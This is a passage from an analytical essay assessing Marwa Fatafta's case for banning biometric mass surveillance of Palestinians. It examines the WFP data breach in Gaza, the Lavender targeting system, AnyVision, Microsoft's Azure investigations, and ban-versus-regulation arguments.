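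In August the foundation began a pilot that let people reserve food online by giving personal information and photo ID. Southey argues that this was voluntary only in name, since those who gave their data could secure a package while others risked going without. Photo ID would have given the foundation people's faces linked to their names, but this is not evidence that anyone ran facial recognition on the images. The foundation closed within six months of opening, according to Doctors Without Borders' *One year on, survivors of violence at Gaza food distribution points* (2026).

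### The World Food Programme breach

Fatafta's staff page at Access Now lists a joint statement about a data breach at the World Food Programme (WFP), a UN agency, though she did not sign it individually. On 14 May 2026, hackers broke into an app that people in Gaza use to register for WFP food and cash. The app was not a facial recognition system. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the exposed data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and location details such as neighbourhoods. Access Now lists much more that the app asked for, including dates of birth, pregnancies, disabilities and how often a family had moved since the war began. Neither list mentions photographs of faces.

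WFP said the breach affected about 600,000 households. More than two million people had registered through the app, a little over three per affected household, so the hackers may have accessed data on nearly everyone registered.

As of June 2026, WFP had not publicly identified the attacker or explained how they got in. A spokesperson said the agency "took immediate action to shut down the platform", contain the intrusion and strengthen security. The agency also said it was unaware of any misuse of the data. But it did not tell recipients about the breach until 31 May, 17 days later, and announced on 2 June that it had suspended the app. Access Now cites reporting by The New Humanitarian, a news outlet, that an independent expert had warned the agency of vulnerabilities two days before the breach.

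### Can hungry people consent?

Access Now and the other signatories of the joint statement argue that people in Gaza faced an "impossible choice between hunger and surrendering their personal information". 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026) makes the same argument more bluntly: "In Gaza, to register was to eat." Agreement means little if refusing could leave a family without food, so an agency can't justify collecting sensitive data simply because people agreed. The signatories say only "absolute operational necessity" could justify the risk.

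This is convincing about consent, but it does not settle whether WFP should have collected the data. An agency that feeds about 1.6 million people a month needs some way to avoid paying twice and to find those in greatest need. WFP said the app helped it prioritise households headed by women and other vulnerable people. The statement also raises the harder question of whether this required an online system with so much detail about each family, updated every time they moved.

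Fatafta herself has made a similar objection to biometrics in aid. In Arab News' *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?*, she called collecting biometric data to identify people "very invasive" and unnecessary, and warned of what could happen if it fell into the wrong hands. A leak of iris scans would be harder to repair than the one in Gaza because people can't change their eyes as they can a phone number.

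The statement's most serious claim is that the exposed data is "exactly the kind of information that fuels the targeting of civilians". Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) notes that the Israeli military reportedly uses surveillance and AI tools to help decide whom to attack, so the fear is reasonable. But the signatories offer no evidence that the military obtained this data or used it in an attack. The risk would also depend heavily on how precise the locations were, since a neighbourhood is far less useful for finding someone than the position of a tent. 7amleh asked WFP to clarify what "location data" meant.

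7amleh adds that since 2025 Israel has demanded personal data on people connected to aid operations as a condition for letting organisations work. Doctors Without Borders and Oxfam refused. These demands don't connect Israel to the hack.

The signatories called on WFP to disclose a full, independent investigation, including the exact number of people affected, and to keep the app offline until it had assessed the risks. They wanted aid organisations to stop collecting personal data until they could justify each use, consult the people concerned, commission donor-funded independent security audits and limit how long they keep records. They insisted that none of this should halt or delay aid, but did not explain how WFP should register people in the meantime.

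## Does her case for a ban hold up?

Fatafta wants governments to ban biometric mass surveillance rather than regulate it. Her case depends mostly on her claim that these systems do harm even when they work properly. If better software and supervision could remove the harm, regulation would be enough. Her other arguments, about exports, war and suppliers, are mainly reasons for people outside the occupied Palestinian territory to act.

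### Does Israel test surveillance on Palestinians and then sell it?

In 2022 Fatafta told Vetch that "most, if not all" of the surveillance technology Israel exports comes from the occupied territories. She said the army tests it there, or private companies founded by former army or intelligence staff do. In her view foreign demand drives the trade, and European and American governments fail to see that technology used on an occupied people will soon turn up elsewhere.

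Proving this for a particular product would require evidence that someone used it on Palestinians, that a foreign buyer later got the same product, and that the first use helped to develop it. A founder's military career shows only that skills moved from the military to the company, and an advertisement that calls a product "combat-proven" shows only what the seller thinks will impress buyers.

The closest case in facial recognition is AnyVision, an Israeli company later renamed Oosto. Microsoft's venture fund invested in it in 2019. After NBC News reported that the Israeli military used AnyVision's software to watch Palestinians, Microsoft commissioned an audit from the law firm Covington & Burling. The auditors confirmed in March 2020 that the software ran at crossings between Israel and the West Bank, but found that it did not power a mass surveillance programme inside the West Bank. Microsoft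 decided to sell its stake anyway. AnyVision also had foreign customers in the same period, including a school district in Texas, but this overlap doesn't show that the company used the crossings to test what it sold in Texas.

There are similar cases outside facial recognition. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, supplied sensors for Israel's barrier in the West Bank and in 2014 won a contract for surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border. The question can't be answered for Red Wolf while its supplier is unknown.

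Some Israeli companies, then, sell abroad the kind of equipment that Israel uses on Palestinians. A few cases can't prove "most, if not all", which is a claim about all of Israel's surveillance exports. But the case for a ban doesn't depend on that claim, because if Red Wolf wrongs the people of Hebron, it does so whether or not anyone exports it.

### Would more accurate software be enough?

In their 2024 essay for Access Now, Fatafta and Leufer consider what happens when such systems malfunction, and then when they work as intended. Their main example is Lavender, a target generation system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Citing +972 Magazine, which revealed the system, they write that Lavender had a 10% error rate. Before authorising a bombing, soldiers only had to check that the target was male, which took about 20 seconds.

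If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, 100 of every 1,000 people on it are there by mistake, and checking their sex would catch only the women among them. Cutting the error rate to 1% would spare 90 of those 100, so accuracy matters a great deal to people listed by mistake. But better accuracy would not protect the families of the other 900 if the army bombs its targets at home, as the essay says it allegedly did with unguided missiles.

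Fatafta and Leufer add that there is no robust way to test how accurate these systems are, because it is hard to verify whether someone belongs to Hamas. This objection is weaker against facial recognition. A tester can run the software on pairs of photographs, knowing which pairs show the same person, and count its mistakes. Developers can use the results to improve the software, and *Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI Supported Biometrics* notes that AI can substantially increase the speed and accuracy of biometric systems. It is still hard to verify whether someone belongs on the watch list, which was the problem for Mosab Abu Toha, whom the software apparently recognised correctly.

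A defender of facial recognition could therefore propose a stricter system. The army would list only named suspects, with evidence for each, and a trained person would compare the photographs and check the identity card before anyone was detained. This would prevent many wrongful stops, provided the person checking was free to reject the computer's match. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output even when other information contradicts it. A person who has 20 seconds for each check and is under pressure to produce targets can provide very little supervision.

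Fatafta and Leufer argue persuasively that better software would not help much in Hebron, because most of the harm comes from correct matches. Even if Red Wolf recognised every resident perfectly, soldiers could still log each trip home, for Palestinians only, and could turn people away more reliably.

Her case for a ban is less persuasive where it relies on a general objection to reducing people to data points. Hospital records and passport gates do that too. It matters more who has to submit to the scan, what the operator wants it for and what happens to someone who refuses.

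### Has face data helped to choose targets?

Fatafta and Leufer also argue that governments can easily turn peacetime surveillance to wartime use. They want to abolish the "surveillance infrastructure, biometric databases" and other tools that make systems like Lavender possible.

Much of what outsiders know about how Lavender works comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. Human Rights Watch believes the tool the officer described was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Analysts start with people they already suspect of links to an armed group. The software looks for characteristics these people share in the surveillance data, then scores the rest of the population by how closely they fit the pattern. According to press reports, officers choose the score above which someone can become a target.

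A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, suggests that those characteristics might include a person's social contacts, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and frequent changes of phone or address. Frequent changes of address are a poor sign of militancy in a war that has forced most of Gaza's people to move.

Human Rights Watch does not list faces among Lavender's likely inputs. Sariel's book, as quoted by +972 Magazine, lists photographs among the useful kinds of data, but it describes such a system in general and doesn't show that Lavender matched faces. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (2025), Rosenzweig and Pacholska wrote that armed forces did not yet appear to have used the technology widely for targeting, though both expected this to change soon. The closest thing to evidence from Gaza is Unit 8200's "hit list"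 of Hamas attackers, but no officer said that facial recognition produced it.

There is better evidence that the military reused other kinds of data. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's largest extended families by surname, along with population figures that matched a census about ten years old. It resembled what journalists had reported about a military system for monitoring evacuations, and officers said that system informed their choice of weapons. If the data was part of the same system, the military had used figures from an ordinary census in its planning.

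The claim therefore holds for some civilian data, but for faces it is still a warning. The warning is reasonable, because Wolf Pack reportedly already holds photographs alongside personal details, and the military would need no new technology to use them for another purpose.

### How much responsibility do suppliers have?

In her 2025 brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta argues that technology companies actively help the Israeli military rather than just selling it infrastructure. She relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, voluntary standards under which companies in conflict zones should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. Microsoft is a useful test of her argument because it investigated the allegations against it twice and reached different conclusions. The main allegation was about phone calls rather than facial recognition.

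Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its cloud platform, Azure, or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August The Guardian reported that the military was using Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, the system captured millions of calls a day. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

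Microsoft hired Covington & Burling, the firm that had audited AnyVision, for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry.

The investigators looked only at Microsoft's own business records, not at what the ministry had stored. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Such commitments limit what a cloud supplier can know, and most customers would want them. But *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those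 who knew most told the least". Fatafta's brief adds that the ministry reportedly bought about 19,000 hours of engineering and consultancy from Microsoft. With staff working that closely with the military, Microsoft had other ways to find out what the military was doing.

Fatafta goes too far when she writes that Microsoft admitted its technology was "complicit". Smith said that evidence supported parts of a news report and that the company wanted to prevent mass surveillance, which is a narrower admission. But she is right that most of the relationship survived. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that it still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI.

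Microsoft published that summary on 4 June 2026, as Davies and Abraham reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). Four weeks earlier, five rights groups had complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that the company had not released its findings as promised. The head of Microsoft's Israeli branch had also left, and EFF, an American digital rights group that signed the letter, said the public shouldn't have to infer how the departure was connected to the investigation.

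The summary did not explain this. It said that the findings had not changed, and that there would be stricter checks before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It also mentioned reports that the ministry had planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If the ministry did move the data, the suspension caused the military some trouble, but the recordings still exist. This supports Fatafta's demand for binding rules, since one company's terms of service can't stop a customer from switching to another provider.

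Criminal liability is much harder to establish. As Fatafta explains, the International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and prosecutors would face problems of evidence, intent and jurisdiction. She calls prosecution "a path worth exploring", which seems fair.

A newer complaint does concern faces. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the corporate watchdog Ekō and the Dutch group The Rights Forum asked the Dutch privacy regulator on 7 December 2026 to investigate Microsoft. Whistleblower documents reportedly link a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands to Al Munasseq, the app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, get medical care, pray or visit family. The app asks permit holders to confirm their return to the West Bank with a selfie and their GPS location, according to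 Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). The complaint says a module in the app is "probably" for facial recognition.

If the app only compares the selfie with the permit holder's photograph, this is verification rather than identification. Still, someone who needs the permit to work has little choice about using it. Microsoft told the news agency Anadolu that it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions, but that for data protection reasons it does not monitor customers' workloads.

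On the same day, a coalition of legal groups asked Microsoft for an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts that may contribute to violations, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

### The case for keeping facial recognition

Israel faces real attacks, and soldiers at a checkpoint have good reason to know who is in front of them. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians under occupation, lets an occupying power take measures of control and security that the war makes necessary. Facial recognition may also help the people it checks. It shortened the queues at crossings into Israel, where it was built into the gates, and Blue Wolf shortened the wait when soldiers stopped someone. A ban on the software would not remove the checkpoints, so residents might wait longer.

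These are good arguments, but they support some uses much better than others. The crossing gates use verification, so a ban on biometric mass surveillance could still allow them. Soldiers can also look someone up in Blue Wolf from an identity card, so the army could save most of the same time without searching for faces. The army's reply to Amnesty's report gave no example of an attack that Red Wolf had stopped. It may have reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can't weigh this benefit without a description of it.

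Human Rights Watch quotes the UN Human Rights Committee's rule that any interference with privacy must be necessary in the given case and proportional to its aim. Rohan Talbot applied such standards to the occupied Palestinian territory in *Automating occupation*, a 2020 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, before the public knew about Blue Wolf or Red Wolf. Talbot weighed Israel's security needs as the occupying power against Palestinians' right to privacy, and concluded that its use of facial recognition was likely to be disproportionate.

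A narrower use could pass the same test. Suppose soldiers search for the faces of known hostages, have no less intrusive way to find them, delete every picture that doesn't match and stop when the search is over. This interferes with the privacy of everyone the camera records, but briefly and for a purpose that could save lives. A search for a few people suspected of planning a particular attack might also pass.

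Red Wolf and the Blue Wolf photo drives look very different. Soldiers said they photographed people without suspecting them of anything, and the database covers only Palestinians and keeps its records. A further difficulty in Hebron is that much of the army's security task is to protect settlers. The International Court of Justice said in its 2024 opinion that protecting settlers can't justify treating Palestinians differently, since the settlements are illegal.

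The legal case for a ban is less clear during active fighting. Human Rights Watch accepts that the laws of war can affect what counts as an unlawful interference with privacy. Rosenzweig and Pacholska go further and argue that the right to privacy does not rule out biometrics in hostilities, although they warn that facial recognition could worsen targeting practices that already stretch the law. Amnesty, by contrast, considers identification unlawful in all circumstances. Lawyers do not agree that existing law prohibits these systems in war, so Fatafta's ban is partly a proposal to change the law.

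### A ban or regulation?

Regulation could in principle allow the hostage search and forbid the rest. It would need a published law, limits on who goes on a watch list, deadlines for deleting pictures, a way to appeal, and an inspector with access to the software. Palestinians in H2 have little means of getting any of this, because they live under a military administration and can't vote for the government that runs it. If the army writes the exceptions and decides when they apply, regulation may change very little.

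One advantage of a ban is that residents could notice some violations themselves. They can't tell whether a camera on a wall recognises faces, but they can see a soldier photographing a family with a phone. However, a ban would also forbid the uses that might pass the legal test, and Israel would have to adopt it, which seems unlikely. The moratorium Al-Haq requests is a sensible middle course, because it would stop the systems now and leave the army to show that a particular use is necessary. I don't expect Israel to accept that either, so outside pressure is most likely to influence suppliers and the governments that regulate them.

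Existing AI laws don't help much there. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as finding missing persons. But it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it doesn't stop European companies from exporting what it prohibits at home. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also leaves out national defence. Fatafta's brief points out that Israel signed that treaty while reports were emerging about its AI targeting in Gaza.

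European privacy law has had more effect, because it also binds companies that process data in Europe. IHRB says Microsoft was alarmed by the legal risk from its servers there, and the Dutch regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for some violations. But a military can avoid the law by moving its data out of Europe. A ban that copied the AI Act's military exemption would not cover Red Wolf or Blue Wolf.
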